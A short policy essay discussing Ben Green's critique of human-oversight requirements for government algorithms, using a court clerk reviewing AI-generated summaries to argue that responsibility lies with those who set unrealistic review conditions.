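A court's policy can hold a clerk responsible for missing an omission in a summary of 300 pages, even if the court gave her only ten minutes to check it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 human oversight policies and argued that people generally can't provide the oversight expected of them. As a result, he argued, the policies create a false sense of security and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for faulty tools.

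A court administrator could reply that imperfect review is better than none. The reviewer with a 70% catch rate stops 35 errors that would otherwise reach the file. Green was also writing about government algorithms in general, including those that help make decisions about people. A clerk checking a date against a filing has a much easier job than an official judging whether a risk score is right.

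This reply is convincing if the court would use the tool anyway. But courts often adopt a tool only because someone has promised that a person will check everything. In that case, the right comparison is between the tool with its reviewer and the old way of working. If summaries written by staff contained 10 material errors per 1,000, and the tool's summaries still contain 15 after review, the tool has made things worse, even though the reviewer catches most of its mistakes.

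Green would keep people in the process. Before agencies adopt an algorithm, he wants them to show that its use is appropriate and that the planned oversight works, and then to submit the plan to public review. A court piloting a summariser could meet much of this demand by planting errors in the summaries and publishing the share that reviewers catch.

It is still fair to blame reviewers in some cases. According to Saxena, a California appeal court reprimanded a trial judge in March 2026 for signing an order without checking the citations that the parties had submitted. That check is usually quick, and a judge has the means to do it. But the clerk with ten minutes for 300 pages could not have done what the policy required, so the court and whoever set her time limit should answer for the omission.
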